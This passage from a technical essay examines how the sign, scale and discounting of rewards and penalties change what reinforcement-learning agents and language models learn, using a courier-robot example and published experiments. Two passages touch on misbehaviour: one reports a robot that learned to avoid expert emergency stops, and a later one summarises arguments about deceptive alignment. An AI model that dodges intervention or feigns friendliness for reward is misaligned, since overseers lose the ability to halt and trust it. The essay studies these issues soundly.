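Jena and colleagues compared the formulas on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Only success ends these two tasks early, while the other three can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four coloured doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into a patch of lava.

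They used 1,000 demonstrations from a trained agent and repeated each training run with three random seeds. The table gives the success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 for each seed. The constant rewards come from fixing D at 0.5.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
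| Negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ended state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with positive rewards kept going until the time limit. A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty without any demonstrations, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the losses. The same reward never worked on RedBlueDoors, because the agent could stop the losses sooner by opening the wrong door.

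The repair by Kostrikov and colleagues did worse than the plain negative formula on four of the five tasks. Jena and colleagues had adapted it to a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the repair gives all endings the same ended state, so a large reward for having finished can hide the difference between finishing well and finishing badly. The 26% result on GoToDoor fits this explanation, since an agent would get about that by opening a door at random. This is a serious weakness for a designer concerned with harm, because a delivery and an injury that both end the trip would lead to the same later reward.

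Their fix is the neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a step looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative when it looks more like the agent's. If a perfect discriminator gives R for expert actions and −R for others, the alternating agent collects −R + γR − γ²R + …, which is negative for any γ below 1, so finishing is always better. The neutral reward had the highest success rate on all three tasks that could end in failure, but it beat the negative formula on them by only 4 to 12 percentage points, which is a small margin for three seeds.

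A formula that can produce both positive and negative rewards may still produce mostly one sign. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that early in training the discriminator easily tells a clumsy agent from the expert, so most of the neutral rewards are negative and agents often learn to end episodes early. The results in Wang's *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) fit this. Wang tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with returns normalised to run from 0 to 1. The neutral reward scored about 0 on Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant, while the positive formula scored above 0.9 on all six tasks. Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought and termination bias more common.

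The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant end when the robot falls, so an incentive to prolong the episode is also an incentive to stay upright. On HalfCheetah, only a time limit ends the episode, so the agent can't choose its length. The sign of the reward made almost no difference there, and all eight formulas scored between 1.09 and 1.11.

Even a positive reward can include too large a constant. Using D as the reward gave a score of 1.11 on Ant, while using e^D gave −0.01. The second reward is always at least 1 per step, however badly the agent imitates the expert, so it is roughly the first reward plus 1.

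### Survival bonuses for walking robots

Designers of walking robots often add a positive constant, called a survival bonus, to the reward at each time step. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested this bonus on a simulated two-legged walker that also earned rewards for moving forward. They trained the walker ten times with each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5 per time step, and left the bonus out when they measured performance. The bonus of 1 worked best by a clear margin. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forward, which earns some reward for speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without ever taking a step.

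Designers still adjust the constant to suit the task. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to move from human motion data, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead shifts and clips learned rewards to keep them all negative, because positive rewards can lead a robot arm that has to complete a task to stay active and never finish. This is reasonable in these tasks because success ends the episode. If hurting a bystander also ended the episode, the same shift would make that harm more attractive to the agent.

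Ending an episode can change behaviour even when the event that ends it carries no reward. In one experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt a robot with an emergency stop, and the training method treated each stop as the end of the task. Although the reward for interventions was always zero, the robot learned to put avoiding stops ahead of doing the task, and its success rate collapsed. The fix was to treat each stop as a truncation, so that training still counted what the robot could have earned afterwards. A designer who ends the courier robot's episode after every injury likewise changes the effective size of the penalty she wrote down. If the robot could still have expected a return of 40, the injury lowers its return by 140, and if it could have expected −40, the injury lowers its return by 60.

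## When does the absolute size of a reward matter?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, whether or not the task ends, as long as the objective consists only of rewards. Many training methods add a second term with its own scale, such as a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten but leaves the second term unchanged, the rewards have ten times as much weight relative to it, and the best policy changes.

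### A charge for leaving the reference model

Developers usually start the reinforcement learning of a language model from a version that already writes fluent answers, called the reference model. They then charge the model for moving its output probabilities away from the reference. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give the usual reasons: the charge keeps the model from over-optimising the reward, and it preserves fluency and variety. For a single prompt, the objective is

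expected reward − β × KL.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities π are from the reference probabilities π₀:

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The divergence is 0 if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

We can find the best probabilities by asking when no small change would help. Adding a sliver of probability to answer y changes the objective at the rate

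R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1),

where R(y) is the reward for y. If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for every answer, which means that log[π(y)/π₀(y)] equals R(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the same derivation in terms of a Lagrange multiplier. There is no second optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence from this solution, and that divergence is 0 only at the solution itself. The formula is much older than language models. As Dymetman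 (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, researchers in control theory and in reinforcement learning had each derived it before people working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the courier robot takes requests through a language model. A customer asks for the fastest way, and the model can suggest a safe road or a short cut through a crowded playground. Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

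odds of the harmful answer = reference odds × exp(−gap/β),

where the gap is the reward for the safe answer minus the reward for the harmful one. If the two answers start out equally likely, β is 1 and the gap is 2, the odds are exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the model still gives the harmful answer about 12% of the time. If the gap is 20, it does so about twice in a billion answers.

| Reward gap | β | Harmful answer, starting at 50% | Harmful answer, starting at 99% |
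|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 93% |
| 20 | 1 | 2 in a billion | 2 in ten million |
| 20 | 10 | 12% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 in a billion | 2 in ten million |

Multiplying the rewards and β by ten leaves the probabilities as they were, because only gap/β enters the formula. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale, which leaves a single ratio, the KL coefficient over the reward scale. Adding a constant to the reward for both answers also has no effect, since the gap stays the same. So one half of the affine invariance survives the KL penalty, and the other half survives only if β changes too. (If the training method normalises rewards before the KL penalty applies, it also changes the gap that enters the formula.)

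The effect of a penalty of 100 therefore depends on β. At β = 1 it makes the harmful answer practically impossible, but at β = 100 it only lowers that answer's probability from 50% to about 27%. Every additional 2.3β in the gap divides the odds by ten, and no finite gap brings them to 0. The effect also depends on how likely the reference model was to give the harmful answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. At β = 1, a gap of 2 is evidence of about 7 to 1 against the harmful answer, so if the reference model gave that answer 99 times in 100, the trained model would still give it about 93 times in 100.

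Some developers reset the reference model during training by replacing it with the current model. Each round of training multiplies the odds by exp(−gap/β) again, so after ten complete rounds a gap of 2 has the effect of a gap of 20. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that k rounds are equivalent to a single round with β divided by k. If a designer set the penalty with one round in mind, the harmful answer would be far rarer after ten, even with the same penalty and β.

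The exponential formula is specific to this divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the target distribution depends on the type of regulariser (the form of the penalty for deviating from the reference model), as well as its strength, the reward and the reference model.

### A bonus for unpredictability

Robots and game-playing agents often have no reference model. Their designers may instead add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, so that the agent keeps trying different ones. The coefficient of this bonus is the temperature, α. The KL divergence from a reference that makes all k actions equally likely is log k minus the entropy, so penalising that divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. For a single choice, the optimal policy gives each action a probability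 proportional to exp(expected reward/α).

The courier robot chooses between making a delivery and staying at the depot, with α at 1. At an injury risk of 15%, the delivery is worth −5 and the robot goes about 0.7% of the time. If the designer divides every reward by ten, the same delivery is worth −0.5 and the robot goes 38% of the time. At a risk of exactly 10%, going and staying are both worth 0, so the robot goes half the time at any scale. The scale therefore determines how sharply behaviour changes on either side of this threshold, whose position still depends on the trade-off ratio.

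In longer tasks the scale can also move the threshold, because the agent counts future entropy as part of a state's value. A state with k equally good actions is worth α log k more than a state with only one such action. Suppose the robot can cross a flowerbed to reach an open square with ten equally good ways onward, or take the path round it to a gate with only one. With α at 1 and no discounting, the square is worth about 2.3 more than the gate. The penalty for trampling the flowerbed is 1, so the robot tramples it about 79% of the time. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 100, the penalty becomes 100 but the extra freedom is still worth 2.3, so the robot almost always walks round.

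Skalse and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping and redistribution never change an entropy-regularised policy at a given temperature, but scaling the rewards can.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used method of this kind, showed how much the reward scale can matter. On the simulated four-legged Ant, small rewards left the policy nearly uniform, and it failed to make use of the reward. Large rewards brought fast progress at first, but the policy soon became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. The reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each task. A successor, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), replaced this tuning with a method that automatically adjusts the temperature α to meet a target entropy chosen by the designer. If all rewards grow tenfold, the α that meets the target also grows tenfold, so the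 policy again doesn't depend on the overall scale. Raising only the injury penalty still changes the policy, because it changes the ratio of the penalty to the other rewards.

A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, including harmful ones. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that this randomness is optimal for some tasks in which the agent doesn't know the goal and tries repeatedly until it succeeds. In their model, the only consequence of a failed attempt is having to try again, so the result doesn't justify leaving some probability of an injury. They also observe that many researchers train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. If the agent takes the most probable action in a single choice, the scale of the rewards has no effect.

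### What people's comparisons fix

When developers learn the reward from people's comparisons, nobody writes down the gap between a safe answer and a harmful one. A network called the reward model infers it from the raters' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability of picking the safe answer = 1/(1 + exp(−b × gap)).

The number b describes how consistent the raters are. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between scores, so the comparisons can't determine that amount. This is harmless because the amount also cancels in the KL formula.

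Preference data don't determine the scale of the reward. If 88% of raters pick the safe answer, b × gap must be 2. Developers usually set b to 1, which makes the gap 2, but a b of 0.1 and a gap of 20 would fit the data equally well. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, a model trained on the first reward gives harmful answers 12% of the time, while one trained on the second gives them 2 times in a billion. Under the usual convention, one unit of learned reward is the difference at which raters pick the better answer 73% of the time.

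With b and β both at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model gives the harmful answer exactly as often as raters picked it. With a smaller β, the model gives the answer most raters preferred more often than they picked it. Matrenok and colleagues, whose method converts rewards into ranks between 0 and 1, say useful values of β are 0.1 or less. At 0.1, even a reward gap of 1 between two answers that started out equally likely reduces the probability of the worse one to about 1 in 22,000.

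The raters' mistakes determine the reward's scale only if b is known. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in that case, unlimited comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible step. Noiseless choices between gambles do not determine the scale. This makes no difference to an agent that only maximises reward, but the scale does affect an agent with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

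Raters may agree for reasons that have little to do with how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same reward gap. If the two errors start out equally likely and that gap reduces the spelling mistake to 1% of answers, it reduces the dangerous advice to about 1% too. Most preference datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which gives no direct estimate of how often raters would agree.

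One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Five raters gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. Only the first model had learned from such amounts, so the result shows that they contain a consistent signal, but not that they measure importance correctly. The sums were also hypothetical. Still, money gives the gaps between answers a common unit across prompts, which plain choices don't.

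That common unit matters because a network shares its parameters across prompts. The KL formula treats each prompt separately, but in practice improving the model on one prompt can make it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a training run on plain comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

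### The best policy and the route to it

The formulas above describe the model that training would produce if it ran to completion. Developers often stop earlier, so the result also depends on the path training takes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that an explicit KL penalty usually had much the same effect as stopping once the model had moved a set distance from the reference. In the 2026 work on reference resets, repeated resets and a smaller β led to similar scores from the reward model, as the formula predicts. But the resets led to significantly higher true reward, which the formula cannot explain.

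The simplest effect of reward size in training is on the size of each update. In plain gradient ascent, each update changes the parameters by the step size times the gradient, and the gradient is proportional to the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten, which may speed up learning or make it unstable. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the correction for one common method, which is to divide the step size by k after multiplying the rewards by k.

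Adaptive optimisers largely correct for the scale of the rewards. Adam, the best-known one, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient is ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold and the update stays practically the same. This cancels only a factor common to the whole gradient, so if the objective includes a KL penalty, larger rewards still increase the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

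Adam also limits the effect of one rare penalty. With its usual settings, a new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the running average of gradients, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the running average of squared gradients. A gradient far larger than all earlier ones therefore moves a parameter immediately by about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2, step sizes, whether the penalty was 100 or 10,000. The parameter keeps moving over later steps because the gradient remains in the first average, for a total of about 32 step sizes. The average of squared gradients also stays high, which makes ordinary updates smaller. After a gradient 1,000 times the usual size, they shrink by a factor of about 30, and this factor takes about 1,400 steps to halve. A very large penalty for a rare injury can therefore slow down learning about deliveries without teaching much more about injuries than a smaller one would.

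Differences in reward scale between tasks cause another problem. *ARROW* (2026), a method for agents that learn several tasks, describes how the tasks with the highest returns dominate the updates to a shared policy, so that the other tasks are effectively ignored. Suppose the courier robot also works in a warehouse, where the reward is 1,000 for a delivery and −10,000 for an injury. Both jobs have a trade-off ratio of ten, but the warehouse rewards produce gradients about a hundred times larger. An injury in the park then counts for little in training, even though its penalty is right relative to the park's deliveries.

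### How a constant changes learning

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also affect learning in a task that never ends, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, it can change the best policy itself. Consider an agent that estimates the value of each action, starts all its estimates near 0, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the designer subtracts 1 per step and γ is 0.99, every true value falls by 100. The estimates for actions the agent has tried soon drop, while those for untried actions are still about 100 too high, so the agent tries them. A positive constant has the opposite effect, making untried actions look worse than tried ones, so the agent keeps repeating actions it has already tried.

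Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting guesses applies to adding a constant to every reward, and Sun and colleagues extended it to neural networks. A negative constant acts like optimistic starting guesses, and a positive one like pessimistic guesses. They tested a negative constant in a grid world where the only reward was 1 for reaching the far corner. The agent learned much faster and did better than one that received a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen places. They recommend a positive constant when an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot test its guesses. A negative constant would encourage the courier robot to try every untested route, including the one through the playground. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but trying these routes in a real park can hurt people.

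Methods that adjust the policy directly respond differently. For each action they sample, they multiply the reward by the gradient of that action's log probability, which is the direction that makes the action more likely. A constant b adds nothing to this product on average:

sum of π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × ∇(sum of π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, but it can add a lot of noise. Suppose a robot has one parameter, which controls a 50–50 choice between a safe route with a reward of 1 and a harmful one with a reward of −1. The gradient of the log probability is +0.5 for the safe route and −0.5 for the harmful one, so either sample produces an update of +0.5, towards safety. Now add 100 to both rewards. The safe route produces an update of 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 and the harmful one 99 × (−0.5) = −49.5. The average is still 0.5, but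 whenever the robot takes the harmful route, the update makes that route more likely. It would take about 10,000 samples to bring the typical error in the estimated average down to 0.5, the size of the average itself.

The usual remedy is a baseline, a number the method subtracts from the reward before computing the update. By the same calculation, a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. Here a baseline of 100 also removes the added noise. Methods that estimate the baseline from data have to relearn it after a shift, and the extra variance remains until they do.

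### A large stake or a large update?

A penalty of 10,000 for an injury might make the trained model treat injuries as an enormous loss, or it might only change the parameters more strongly when it arrives. Lang, Pope and Grietzer discussed a related question in a short online dialogue that builds on the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Pope argues that a reward function has no meaning beyond its effect in training, which is to reinforce whatever internal processes led to the rewarded behaviour. For example, if an agent can win a game only by being nice, relabelling "reward for winning" as "reward for winning and being nice" changes none of the training updates.

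He adds that an agent gets no reinforcement from actions it never tries. If the courier robot never injures anyone in training, neither a penalty of 100 nor one of 10,000 produces any updates. This is a strong reason not to treat the number in the code as a measure of what the trained robot has at stake.

Lang raises the opposing possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a capable agent is friendly only because it has worked out that friendliness brings reward, and might stop once it has enough power. An agent that reasons about its reward like this could also take the size of a penalty into account. Lang considers the reply that training reinforces friendliness either way, but remains sceptical, noting that powerful people often lose much of their morality. The dialogue contains no experiments and doesn't discuss penalty size, so it doesn't settle whether that size matters.

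The effect of a reward's size depends on the kind of agent. A robot that estimates the return of each action and picks the highest takes the penalty into account, provided it has learned accurate estimates. A language model trained with a KL penalty needs no such estimate, but the reward gap still affects its probabilities. According to Matrenok and colleagues' equations, the gap at the optimum equals β times the change in the log odds between two answers. If β is 1 and there are only two possible answers, a fall in one answer's probability from 50% to 12% corresponds to a gap of about 2.

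That trace covers only the choices the model faced in training. The two views lead to different predictions when a trained model faces an unfamiliar risk. If it has acquired the designer's stakes, with an injury as bad as ten deliveries are good, it should begin to refuse trips at an injury risk of about 10%, even in places it has never seen. If training only strengthened and weakened particular habits, it could begin refusing at any level of risk.

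## How large must a penalty for harm be?

The courier robot's 10% limit comes from weighing a possible injury against a single delivery. Some harms bring a benefit that lasts much longer than one trip, and a penalty of 100 may then be far too small.

### One harm against a stream of benefits

Suppose a snack seller's stall blocks the best path through the park. If the robot rams the stall, it injures the seller, who never comes back. The clear path then brings an extra reward of 2 at every step for ever, which is worth

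2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ).

When γ is 0.9, the clear path is worth 20. Ramming the stall returns 20 − 100 = −80, so the robot should leave the seller alone. When γ is 0.99, the clear path is worth 200 and ramming returns +100, so the robot should ram the stall. Ramming breaks even when γ is 0.98.

A one-off penalty outweighs a permanent gain of b per step only if it is larger than b/(1 − γ). A penalty of 100 therefore deters gains of up to 10 per step at a γ of 0.9, up to 1 at 0.99 and up to 0.1 at 0.999. Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to harm. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, suggests 0.99 on technical grounds for a delivery robot that earns a reward only on arrival, but uses 0.9 in training. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the necessary penalty ten times larger. Without discounting, the necessary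 penalty depends on the length of the episode. The gain from the clear path reaches 100 after 50 steps, so a penalty of 100 is large enough in an episode of 40 steps but not in one of 60.

Adding new sources of task reward also weakens a penalty whose value stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer later rewards the robot for collecting litter and carrying advertisements along the clear path. If this raises the gain from 2 to 12 per step, the path is worth 120 and ramming the stall is optimal for the robot. The designer therefore has to check the penalty again whenever she gives the robot another job.

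### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate a sufficient ethical weight instead of guessing it. Their method needs a complete description of the environment: a finite list of states and actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and three reward functions. R₀ is the task reward, R_N is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher return on either moral reward. It is ethical-optimal if, in addition, no other ethical policy does better at the task. The aim is to find a weight w such that every optimal policy for the reward

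R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal.

They proved that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy exists. An unethical policy may have a higher task return than the best ethical policy, but its moral return is lower. It loses overall once

w > (lead in task return) / (shortfall in moral return).

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it rules out all the unethical policies. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the result using a single reward for following norms. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023), by the original team, extends the method to several agents.

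Checking every policy would take far too long, so the algorithm first finds only those that are best for some positive w. It uses a variant of value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In this variant, each state keeps a set of value vectors, with separate task and moral entries, instead of one number. From the remaining policies, the algorithm picks those with the highest moral return. It then compares them with the others in every state and chooses a weight just above the largest ratio.

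Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrated the method on a version of the public civility game, in which rubbish blocks the agent's way. The agent gets 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other step, −10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent, and 10 for pushing it into a bin. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | Task return | Return from norms | Return from praise | Best when w is |
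|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The ratio above gives the two thresholds. Throwing the rubbish gains 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.4 in task return and loses 10 in moral return, so its threshold is 0.24. Skipping the bin gains 1.68 and loses 2.4, so its threshold is 0.7. With the weight set to 0.71, an agent trained with a standard method learned to use the bin. A weight of 0.25 would have been enough to stop the agent from throwing rubbish at anyone, and the higher weight is needed only for the praiseworthy detour to the bin.

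These thresholds depend on the discount factor too. The published returns fit a γ of 0.7, with the three policies reaching the goal on the fourth, fifth and sixth steps. At a γ of 0.99, the extra step needed to use the bin would reduce the return by much less, and the threshold for the same three policies would fall from 0.7 to about 0.12. A higher γ allows a smaller weight here because ethical behaviour only delays the agent briefly, but it called for a larger penalty at the snack stall, where ethical behaviour meant giving up a lasting benefit.

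### The bridge-rescue experiments

Dargasz applied the method to a simulated robot that carries a parcel across a river on a seven-by-seven grid. People walk about, sometimes fall into the water, and drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot collides with someone on the narrow bridge, it pushes that person into the river. A delivery and a rescue each count 1, and a push counts −1. The ethical weight multiplies the values for rescues and pushes.

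The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 for a robot that always begins at its usual starting point, and 3.56 for one that could be in any state. The higher weight comes from a single kind of situation, in which the robot is about to reach its delivery point and has to turn back to rescue someone.

A simplified version shows why turning back needs such a large weight. Suppose a delivery ends the episode, the rescue would come 10 steps later than the delivery, and turning back would delay the delivery by 20 steps. With γ at 0.9, the robot compares an immediate reward of 1 with

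0.9¹⁰ × w + 0.9²⁰,

so w must be above about 2.5. At a γ of 0.99, about 0.2 would do. A designer who considered only trips from the usual starting point would choose a weight about one seventh of what the hardest state requires.

Dargasz trained the weighted agent at 3.45, slightly below the computed minimum, so the guarantee did not cover the hardest state. For comparison, Dargasz built a reason-based agent, which keeps a list of rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them". The agent learns the rules and their order of priority from feedback, here from a program that stood in for a human judge. Separate networks handle deliveries and rescues, and another blocks actions likely to push someone off the bridge. The judge taught the agent to put rescuing first if the two duties conflict. Each agent then went through 1,000 test episodes:

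| | Weighted agent | Reason-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 874 | 631 |
| Rescues | 874 | 631 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 0 | 44 |

Both agents rescued someone in every episode where anyone was in the water. The weighted agent had more people to rescue because it had learned where a walker would fall in, and went there and waited. The reason-based agent carried on with its delivery until someone fell, and often finished before anyone did.

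The 44 pushes all happened when someone was drowning and another person stood in the way. The reason-based agent went straight ahead, as its rules required. The weighted agent waited for the bridge to clear, because a push carried a penalty of 1, while delaying the rescue by one step reduced its reward only slightly. The ethical weight multiplies both the penalty and the rescue reward, so their relative size determined whether the agent pushed or waited.

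Dargasz thinks the weighted agent succeeded partly by overfitting, that is, by relying on details of its training world. It had learned how long people could stay afloat, which the judge was assumed not to know. This is a fair warning about deploying the agent elsewhere, but the weighted agent clearly behaved better on the map that both agents trained on.

### Making the penalty very large

Any weight above the minimum is enough, so a designer might skip the calculation and choose an enormous one. In principle, this leads to the same best policy as any other sufficient weight if the robot can avoid the harm with certainty.

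Suppose each delivery carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury, which the robot can avoid only by staying at the depot. If injuries are the only moral concern, the ethical policy, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define it, is the one with the fewest expected injuries, so the robot must never go out. The penalty needed to guarantee this is 10 divided by 0.000001, or 10 million. A designer who wants any deliveries has to accept some risk and choose a smaller penalty.

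In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) provide some evidence on moderately large penalties. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or eats the creatures it meets. In one task, the base penalty for killing a harmless creature such as a cow was 10, which they multiplied by weights from 0.1 to 10 to give penalties from 1 to 100. An agent trained without the penalty had an average return of 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. With the strictest weights, kills fell almost to zero and the average return fell to about 31. The agents did not become too cautious to play, because they could grow plants to eat instead.

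Large penalties can also make training unstable, because a rare event may dominate an update. Singh and colleagues report stable training for all their methods, although one run collapsed in another task, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. Their largest penalty was less than three times the return of a normal episode, and they capped the size of each gradient, which limits the effect of any single penalty. Their results are therefore little evidence of how training would behave with penalties of 10,000 or more.

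### A penalty that adjusts during training

In a constrained problem, the training method can search for the penalty itself. Singh and colleagues tested a common version, which sets a budget for the average number of violations per episode and changes the penalty after each update:

new penalty = old penalty + η × (average violations − budget).

The step size η controls how fast the penalty changes, and the method keeps it between 0 and a fixed maximum. Suppose the courier robot starts with a penalty of 100, a budget of 0.05 injuries per trip and an η of 1,000. The penalty rises to 130 if recent trips averaged 0.08 injuries, and falls to 80 if they averaged 0.03.

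This method deals with the problem of added jobs as long as training continues. When new task rewards make a harm more attractive, violations increase, and the penalty rises until violations are back within the budget or the penalty reaches its maximum. The penalty adjusts only if violations occur, so a designer would want this to happen in a simulator. The budget also limits only the average per episode, so ninety-nine episodes with no injuries and one with five would meet a budget of 0.05 exactly.

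### Strict priority and budgets for single episodes

Under strict priority, the agent compares moral returns first and considers the task only to break ties. No task reward can then justify a harm that lowers the moral return, even if new jobs or a higher discount factor increase the task return. But exact ties are rare when outcomes involve chance, so a courier robot with this rule would stay at the depot to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, as it would with a penalty of 10 million.

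Strict priority can be excessive even without risk. In one of Dargasz's maps, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot can go straight to that person or take a slightly longer route past the delivery point. Both agents took the direct route. Dargasz thinks delivering the parcel first would probably have been morally acceptable, and most people would presumably agree if the delay was short.

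The weighted agent also avoided the delivery point when the agent was next to it. A delivery ended the training episode, so by delivering first the agent would have lost the chance to earn the rescue reward. If the episode had continued after the delivery, the agent would have had no reason to walk round the delivery point.

A softer version of strict priority ignores the task only after the agent exceeds a limit. Singh and colleagues gave each episode the score

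score = gate × task return − charge × violations.

The gate is a smooth switch that stays close to 1 while the number of violations is within the budget and drops almost to 0 above it. With a budget of one kill, a penalty of 1 per kill and a task return of 34, an episode with one kill scores about 33 and an episode with two scores about −2. The second kill lowers the score by about 35, regardless of how many earlier episodes had no kills. A constant penalty subtracts the same amount for every kill, so two kills in one episode lower the total score as much as one kill in each of two episodes.

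Singh and colleagues compared three agents on the killing task over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjustable penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The result in the last row is not as bad as it looks. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a kill was 1, but Singh and colleagues estimate the marginal value of a kill at about 2.5, so the penalty was too small. The agent also killed nearly twice as often per step as the other two, which alone explains some of its bad episodes.

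The comparison with the adjustable penalty is fairer, because those two agents had nearly the same return and killed at nearly the same rate. The difference between them is small on this task but was much larger in the wood-cutting task. There, at similar returns, the agent with a budget for each episode had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the adjustable penalty. Singh and colleagues caution that their settings gave the agent with the budget little reason to use it in the wood-cutting task. They also used only three training runs per setting and a single game.

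A budget of one also allows the first kill, and the agent used this allowance in about half of its episodes. That may not matter for creatures in a game, but few people would accept a delivery robot that was allowed to injure one pedestrian per trip. With a budget of zero, kills almost disappeared and the return fell to 30.9, about the same as with the strictest fixed weights.

### Filters based on reasons

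The reason-based agent's rules determine what it must do, and the reward for a delivery does not affect them, so the agent never weighs deliveries against moral duties. An explicit order of priority is also easier to inspect and correct than a set of numbers.

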